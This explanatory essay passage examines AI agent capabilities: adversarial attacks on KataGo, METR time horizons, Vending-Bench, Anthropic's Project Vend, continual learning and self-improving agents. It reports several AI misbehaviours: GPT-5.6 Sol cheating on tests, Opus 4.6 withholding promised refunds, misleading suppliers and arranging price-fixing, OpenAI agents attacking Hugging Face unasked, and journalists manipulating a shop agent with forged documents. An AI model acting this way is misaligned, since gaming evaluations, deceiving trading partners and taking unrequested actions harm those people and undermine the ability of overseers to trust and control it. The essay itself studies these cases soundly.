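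The adversarial program's most effective strategy against the Go program KataGo was to let it build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. A player captures a group in Go by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and searching further ahead helped less than one might expect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

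Self-play probably left this gap because neither side had any reason to create such rings. KataGo had played an enormous number of games, but only against opponents that played much as it did. The attacker steered it into positions that had hardly ever come up in those games.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and this retraining worked against the original attacker. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues trained new attackers against this version and two other defences. The new attackers won 91% of games against the retrained KataGo, 81% against a program that had been through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against one with a different kind of network. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring, so the defences had not removed the known weakness.

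A very strong system can evidently still have a large blind spot. The attacks exaggerate the risk of accidental failure, since an ordinary opponent would almost never stumble on the trick. But an agent running a shop may face customers and rivals who look for weaknesses deliberately. If one of them finds a way to get goods at a loss to the shop, the same method may work on every copy of the agent until someone fixes the flaw.

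### Generalisation or wider coverage

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble the first. He also suggested that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models do better on tests than in practical use.

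The main reply is that broad enough training makes this weakness less important. In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, compared reinforcement learning to language modelling before GPT-3. Developers used to fine-tune a separate model for each task, but GPT-3, trained on a huge variety of text, could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Mechanize expects reinforcement learning on thousands of varied tasks to have a similar effect. The company would profit if developers agreed, but GPT-3 is a real precedent for the argument.

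This reply combines the claim that developers can cover most situations an agent will meet with the claim that varied training also makes the agent better at unfamiliar ones. Suppose a shop's agent handles N requests a week, a fraction c of which are of a kind its training covered, and succeeds on a fraction g of the rest. It will then fail on N × (1 − c) × (1 − g) unfamiliar requests a week. With 1,000 requests, 99% coverage and success on half of the unfamiliar requests, it fails on five a week. Raising coverage to 99.5% would halve this number, and so would raising success on unfamiliar requests to 75%.

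Coverage may be enough for a job that stays much the same. But each time an agent with an open-ended goal expands its activities, it takes on work that its training covered less well. People also respond to what it does, and Lehman and colleagues argue that this constant invention by others is why nobody can list future situations in advance. The agent therefore needs a high g as well as a high c.

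Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 could reflect either a better general ability to learn rules or a great deal of practice at similar games, and the evidence so far does not clearly show which. The result also counts against only one reading of Sutskever's claim. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people needed, but he was also talking about how much training a model needs before it can do such things, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much Astra had. The human testers may also have played video games for years.

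A better test would give a model a new kind of task, unlike any public benchmark and designed after the model's training ended. If the model's first score were close to that of people who were also new to the task, practice on that task could not explain it. If scores began near zero and rose only in models released after the task was published, that would suggest coverage in the training data. The harness would have to preserve the model's memory from the start, or a low first score might again reflect forgetting.

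Researchers could also train models on data they fully control and leave out an entire kind of situation. If models succeed mainly because their training covered similar situations, adding more varied examples of other kinds should barely help with the missing one. If training teaches a general skill, performance on the missing kind should rise as the variety grows. Lv and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment and found that performance depended mostly on coverage, with some transfer. Repeating it with larger models and hundreds of kinds of change would show whether the transfer grows. To test Sutskever's comparison, researchers would also need to have people attempt the same tasks and record how much relevant practice each person had beforehand.

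## Pursuing an open-ended goal for weeks with fixed weights

An agent that handles each new situation well can still fail over several weeks. It may lose track of its goal, repeat old mistakes or build on an error it never noticed. An open-ended goal makes these failures more likely, because the agent must keep deciding what to do next.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate this time, usually by timing people, and run the agent on each task six times. They then fit a curve relating the agent's success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%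 success.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants tasks that people could not easily divide among themselves, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault.

The best models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called such forecasts "much too conservative" because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

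These recent values are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

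GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated, exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks as intended. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

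### What a 16-hour horizon implies for a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's measured horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate an agent's chances on such a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of the task, measured in human working time. If it gets through each hour with probability q, it gets through t hours with probability q^t. Writing h for the 50% horizon, where q^h = 1/2, gives

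success = 2^(−t/h).

With h = 16 hours, an agent succeeds at 50% of 16-hour tasks, 25% of 32-hour tasks and about 0.1% (2^(−10)) of 160-hour tasks. This assumes that the agent never repairs a fatal mistake.

The formula also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting 2^(−t/h) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, or about 5.2 hours when h is 16. METR's chart put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, which is at most 0.19 of its 50% horizon. The model therefore fails on short tasks more often than it would if its failure rate were constant.

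Ord later changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate falls as a task continues. The revised formula is success = 2^(−(t/h)^k). A k of 1 gives the old formula, and a smaller k means more of the failures come early. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for agents, compared with about 0.37 for people. METR uses a different curve, success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). A β of about 0.84 reproduces both of Mythos Preview's figures if its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours.

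| Assumption, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 80% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 0.1% |
| Falling rate, k = 0.6 (typical of agents) | 2.4 hours | 6% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.84 | 3.1 hours | 13% |
| Falling rate, k = 0.37 (typical of people) | 45 minutes | 20% |

The choice of curve thus changes the prediction for a month of work more than a hundredfold, and METR has almost no tasks long enough to test that prediction. The curves also differ for very reliable work, where Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's curve than on METR's.

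A falling failure rate could come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't correct their own mistakes. Suppose an agent never repairs a fatal mistake, and its half-life is 4 hours on half of the tasks and 64 hours on the rest. It would succeed at 45% of 16-hour tasks and still at 9% of 160-hour tasks, because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. METR's data contain some of this mixing. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

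Better self-correction would let agents complete much longer tasks. If an agent with a constant failure rate learned to repair 90% of the mistakes that now ruin its work, its failure rate would fall to a tenth and its horizon would grow tenfold. Its chance of completing the 160-hour task would rise from 0.1% to 50%. But an agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and the research agents described earlier often accepted their own faulty checks.

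An open-ended goal also leaves more room to recover from mistakes than METR's tasks do. A program that fails its tests scores zero, whereas a shop that buys the wrong stock loses some money but can keep trading. Ord's formula is a better guide to mistakes that an agent cannot undo, such as bankruptcy or a serious breach of the law.

### The same models in ordinary work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that favour agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to limitations that METR acknowledges: software scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or punish mistakes heavily.

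Records from inside AI companies suggest that these differences matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own in 2026.

| Human time the task would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's chart would make these task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

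Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizons as the length of an ordinary assignment. But much of the gap, though not all of it, arises because METR times people who are new to a piece of work. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so a four-hour METR task might take an experienced researcher less than half an hour.

OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement, with success on the longer tasks nearly tripling in seven months. They fit the falling failure rate better than the constant one. If tasks in the second group take twice as long as those in the first, a constant failure rate would reduce success from 46% on the first group to 0.46², or 21%, on the second, but OpenAI reports 35%.

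*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR evaluations in November. They include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

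### A simulated business that runs for a year

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, has most of what METR's tasks lack. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, with $500 to start and a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each step is easy, so the test measures whether an agent can keep doing simple things sensibly over about 25 million tokens.

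Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, while a person who played once finished with $844. The model's worst run ended at $476, below its starting balance. Every model broke down in some runs, often after assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and reported the charge to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns were not clearly related to when the context window filled up, so a larger window would not necessarily have prevented them.

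A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, followed in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries, customers who want refunds and suppliers who try to overcharge. Andon Labs scores each agent by its final bank balance.

| Model | Date | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $1,473 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |

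By then, models could run the business profitably for a whole simulated year, which resolves the simplest doubt about whether they can keep to a goal. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly eight times as much as Opus 4.6 made. The estimate depends on the simulation's rules, so it reveals little about real vending machines, but it suggests that the best agents stopped at modest improvements to an adequate plan.

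Opus 4.6, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, also made money unethically. It promised refunds that it did not send, misled suppliers about its other orders and, in a version with several competing agents, persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Agents have also taken unplanned actions outside simulations. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

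### Anthropic's real shop

The office shop in the earlier examples was Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs. Its first phase lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800, partly because it sold the metal cubes at a loss. Around 1 April, the agent claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it expressed alarm and tried to contact Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after attributing the episode to an April Fools' joke. Anthropic never established exactly what triggered the episode.

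A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer Claude models and gave the agent better records of its customers, stock and costs. The business also opened in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, instead of promising whatever the customer wanted.

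Another AI agent acted as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. They ran on the same underlying model, which may explain why the executive was poor at correcting the other agent's faults.

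Journalists at the Wall Street Journal then tested a similar machine in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a games console, and used forged documents to persuade it that the board had suspended the chief executive. The machine lost hundreds of dollars. Better models and procedures had fixed much of the ordinary shopkeeping, but the agent was still unreliable when people tried to mislead it. Luna's losses in 2026 are further evidence that an agent that makes a profit in simulation won't necessarily make one in a real shop.

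### Choosing useful subgoals

An agent running a shop can find its next task in empty shelves and customer complaints. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, October 2025) studied an agent that had to invent its own tasks. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and could read and write files and run code. In each run, it read its notes, proposed a task, tried to complete it and could record what it had done for the next run.

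The agent was good at completing the tasks it set itself but poor at choosing them. Without supervision, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that these are common exercises in training data. Sometimes the agent forgot to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the answer without the task, and then set itself the same task again. When a user asked for more novelty, the next run improved, but the agent did not save the advice and the improvement soon faded. Asking the agent to record the task, the action and the outcome together produced the most varied work.

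The study reports observations without scores, and a model with 4 billion weights is a poor guide to the best agents of 2026. Nachkov and colleagues think developers could train models to choose better tasks, since current ones have probably had little practice at it. Much stronger agents still produced studies with familiar topics and small variations in November 2026, which suggests that the weakness remains.

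A clear measure of progress makes the choice easier. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, and they can always try to reduce it further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a recent record.

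GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR roughly estimated, from two contributors' accounts and a model's judgement, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. Agents were better value only on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best agent. The test measures how much an agent gains from continuing after it has used up its first good ideas, which time horizons don't measure. It did not include GPT-6 Astra. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could be incorporated, but that many weren't very original.

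### How an agent adapts while its weights stay the same

New text can change what an agent does without changing its weights. If the agent reads in the shop's notes that a supplier delivers late on Fridays, it can order on Wednesday. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it can be much faster than training because a single clear sentence may be enough.

A year of Vending-Bench 2 can produce 60 to 100 million tokens, so a context window of a million tokens holds between 1% and 2% of the run. The agent has to summarise the rest or store it in files, and each summary can lose something that seemed unimportant at the time.

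*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports an example of this loss in an agent that kept notes on the lessons it learned and rewrote them as it worked. When the notes had reached 18,282 tokens, the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes. The paper proposes storing lessons as separate entries and changing only a few at a time, which improved results on agent tasks by an average of 10.6% over the methods it was compared with.

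Agents can save working programs too. Voyager, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, wrote a short program for each new skill, tested it and added it to a library. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a program for making a pickaxe could reuse the one for collecting wood. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, with no change to GPT-4's weights. When the researchers replaced the goals it chose with a random sequence, it found 93% fewer items.

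Notes and programs suit knowledge that an agent can put into words or code, but they work less well for skills that people learn by practice, such as sensing that a customer is about to leave or recognising which research idea will waste a month. An agent can write "be more sceptical of large orders", but it still has to decide which orders are suspicious using the same weights. If it judges such cases badly, its notes about them may also be bad.

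### Whether agents need to keep learning in their weights

Continual learning would let an agent turn its experience into lasting changes in its weights. Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that its absence was a major reason companies could not hand more work to AI. He compared using notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student play once, then giving written instructions to the next student. No instructions would enable a beginner to play well on the first try. He pointed out that human employees become valuable by learning a firm's preferences and learning from their own mistakes over months.

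Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier. On his view, an agent may not need to learn a trade from experience if broad training has already taught it much of what an employee would learn on the job and it can read the firm's records. A context window of a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read, and developers can lengthen it.

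METR's time horizons compare agents with newcomers, such as newly hired contractors, so they already reflect the agents' broad knowledge. An experienced employee may be several times faster than a newcomer, largely because of what they have learned on the job. An agent that starts each assignment as a very capable newcomer can do a great deal, but notes alone may not make it as fast as an experienced employee.

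Researchers have made some progress on changing weights after training. The main obstacle is still that models lose old skills when they learn new material, a problem Sutton calls curable. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this loss in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a model new facts and then retesting it on questions it could answer before. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score on those questions by 89%, and a common method that trains only a small set of added weights reduced it by 71%. Their method stores knowledge in a large table of memory slots and changes only the slots that the new facts use unusually heavily. With this method, the model learned the facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

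*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) lets a model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes out some of its implications and trains on them, and reinforcement learning rewards the versions that lead to better answers. When tested without access to the passage, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on the material it had learned to write. But as it trained on more passages in sequence, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

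*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses in-context learning to guide changes to a model's weights. One copy of the model sees a worked example and another does not, and training moves the second copy's answers towards the first's. Because the model trains on its own attempts, it forgets less of what it already knew. The model learned new skills better than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, and could learn several in sequence without losing the earlier ones. The method needs good examples, which an agent trying an untested business plan would not have.

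*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system closer to an agent that learns while pursuing a single goal. It applies reinforcement learning to one problem at a time, so its model's weights change during the search, unlike AlphaEvolve's. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, it lowered the best known upper bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote some GPU programs that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. A computer could quickly score solutions to all of these problems.

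Fast feedback also explains the best commercial example. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining the model behind its code suggestions several times a day on users' reactions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Cursor could do this because it received hundreds of millions of requests a day and could see within seconds whether a programmer had accepted a suggestion, whereas a shop's sales figures give much slower feedback.

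Changing an agent's weights would not remove this delay, and it would create a new risk that customers who talked a shop's agent into discounts would train it to give more. The shop's owner could not correct that habit by deleting a line from the agent's notes. Developers would also have to keep testing a system that no longer matched the version they had approved.

None of these experiments followed an agent through months of varied work, so they cannot settle the disagreement between Patel and Amodei. A direct test would run two copies of the same agent in comparable businesses for a year, both with the same good notes, but with fixed weights in one and regular weight updates in the other. If Patel is right, the agent with updates should increasingly outperform the other, especially in work that is hard to describe. If Amodei is right, the gap should be small and shrink as context windows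 grow. The progress from Vending-Bench to Vending-Bench 2 does not test this, because each higher score came from a new model, not from an agent that had learned from its own earlier years in business.

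## Whether agents need to change their own hardware

The agents in Vending-Bench improved only when a company trained a better model, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence could improve its own code and hardware. An agent could change its code, its weights or its chips, and some of these are much harder to change than others. An agent that can't rebuild its chips might still be able to change its code or weights, though some people conclude that it must remain far below Bostrom's superintelligence.

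| Change | Who can make it today | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the code around the model | The business running the agent, or an agent with permission to edit its own files | Minutes to weeks |
| Training existing weights further | The developer, or anyone with an open model and some rented chips | Hours to weeks |
| Training a new model | A small number of well-funded companies | Months |
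| Renting more chips of an existing kind | Anyone who can pay | Minutes, if a provider has spare ones |
| Designing and making a new chip | Chip designers and manufacturers | A year or more |

An agent built on a commercial model can rewrite its scaffolding but not its weights, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. An agent built on an open model could retrain itself, though it would need good examples or a checker to learn from.

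### Moving to better machines

A program, unlike a human mind, can move to faster hardware. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Adapting the software to a different kind of chip may take engineers much longer, but developers do this routinely. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

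An agent needs access to good hardware more than the ability to make it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. An agent that kept a constant share of this capacity would have about 36 times as much after three years, without designing any chips itself.

Their figures also give a rough idea of how much extra hardware helps. Models trained with ten times as much computation score about 15 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate comes from comparing different models, so better training methods may account for some of the difference.

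Better software can substitute for more chips. An algorithm that reaches the same ability with a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms improve about threefold every year. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. If running costs also fell threefold in a year, the AI that cost Luna's shop about $20,000 over five months would then cost less than $7,000 for the same period.

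An agent that rents hardware still needs money and a willing provider, and it depends on people who can switch its machines off. A superintelligence running on rented chips would have the same problem, even if it could design a better chip.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that improves its own code. They named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They began with a simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times:

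1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and joins the archive.

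The strongest agents then attempted a larger set of problems. The best one solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A good engineer might have made many of the same changes. The agent gave itself tools to view part of a file and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a problem and using a model to choose the best. Improving the agent that did the rewriting mattered too, because gains soon tapered off when the original agent did all the rewriting. The archive helped the system recover from bad changes, and the best agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents.

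The model's weights stayed the same throughout. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19% of the problems with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. The newer model was thus no better until it had better code. However, the original code was deliberately basic, and the evolved agent still did worse than the best commercial ones. Some improvements also suited one benchmark more than another, since the agent that evolved on Polyglot solved only 24.5% of the SWE-bench problems.

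New code can help an agent use its model's knowledge better, but the model must still be able to write or recognise a good answer. One run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, whereas testing 80 versions of a shopkeeping agent in a single shop for a month each would take nearly seven years.

The original system could not change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because retraining is expensive and complex.

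### How much AI research AI does

AI companies can connect all three kinds of change, because their agents write code for training the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code has become the bottleneck. According to Anthropic, its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

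Research speeds up much less than coding. If writing code takes 40% of the time on a project and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.5 times faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before. If people also have more code to review, the gain is smaller still.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure measures how much work the company delegates, which can rise much faster than the pace of research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

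Employees give higher estimates. Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that such surveys are hard to calibrate. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them 20% faster.

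OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but spending cannot show how much the agents speed up discoveries.

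There is also some evidence about judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Judgement matters because fast coding helps little if people still have to choose every research direction.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit that such remaining human tasks impose. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, with unlimited computing power, and a fixed number of people do the rest. Research can then become at most

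1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as fast. The number σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and the formula applies when it is between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the tasks allows at most a fourfold speedup, and automating 90% allows a hundredfold one. METR makes a related criticism of Anthropic's earlier report, which in its view overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

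### What AI has contributed to chips

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found a better formula for multiplying matrices, has also saved Google computing power. In May 2025 the company said that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, equivalent to 7,000 extra chips in a fleet of a million. AlphaEvolve also made a frequently used part of Gemini's training code 23% faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's advances reduced training time by 1%.

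Both savings came from using existing chips better. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a chip, and Google's engineers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming processor. This improved the kind of hardware that runs Google's models, but it was a small change to a design that people had already made.

AlphaChip, another Google system, handles a larger part of chip design. It uses reinforcement learning to decide where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as those that could take engineers months.

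Other chip researchers disputed the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built their own version and found that a commercial tool and an older search method often outperformed it. Igor Markov, who worked for a company that sells chip design software, argued that the *Nature* paper lacked the evidence to support its claims. Google replied that Kahng's team had used much less computation and had not trained the system on other chips first, which the original method required.

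Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI processors, for more components each time. This is good evidence that Google's engineers find AlphaChip useful. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, because outsiders cannot rerun the comparison on Google's secret designs.

Newer systems attempt more of the design work. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in about 12 hours. The agent used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could make the chip from that layout. Leading AI chips are also far more complicated than this processor. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to automate much more of chip design.

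Even if an agent could design a chip instantly, manufacturing it could still take months. Google took 15 months to design, build and install its first AI processor, which was unusually fast. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, says that manufacturing a chip can take up to 26 weeks. If manufacturing took six of Google's 15 months, instant design would have made the project only 2.5 times faster. Building a new factory takes longer. The chip manufacturer TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

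An AI that improved itself only through new chips would have to wait months between generations, while the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new version every few hours. This makes hardware redesign a poor route to rapid self-improvement, at least until machines can make chips much more quickly. But software research needs computing power, so a fixed supply of chips could slow it down.

### Why unlimited researchers might only double progress

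AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. Suppose research output is

Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L),

where K is computing power and L is the amount of research labour, including work by AI. Both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Doubling labour raises output to 1.33, and ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82. With unlimited labour, 0.5/L falls to zero but 0.5/K remains, so output can never exceed 2. Twice as many chips would raise this ceiling to 4.

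The ceiling depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ), in which a negative ρ means that each input limits the other. In the example above, ρ is −1. The table shows how much faster research becomes if computing power stays fixed.

| ρ | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
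|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |

Forethought, a research organisation, reports that economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI, a research institute, used a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to about −0.4. That value would limit AI progress to roughly six times its present speed.

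Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible than a factory. Researchers can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and choose better ones, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. Economists also measure what happens when a company hires more workers rather than much cleverer ones. Forethought therefore guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would matter little at first and a great deal later. It bases this guess partly on conversations with AI researchers about how fast progress could go, so the guess is much less certain than the formula makes it seem.

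Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well computing power and researchers substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period. If firms respond to such a change by greatly increasing the computing power they use per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

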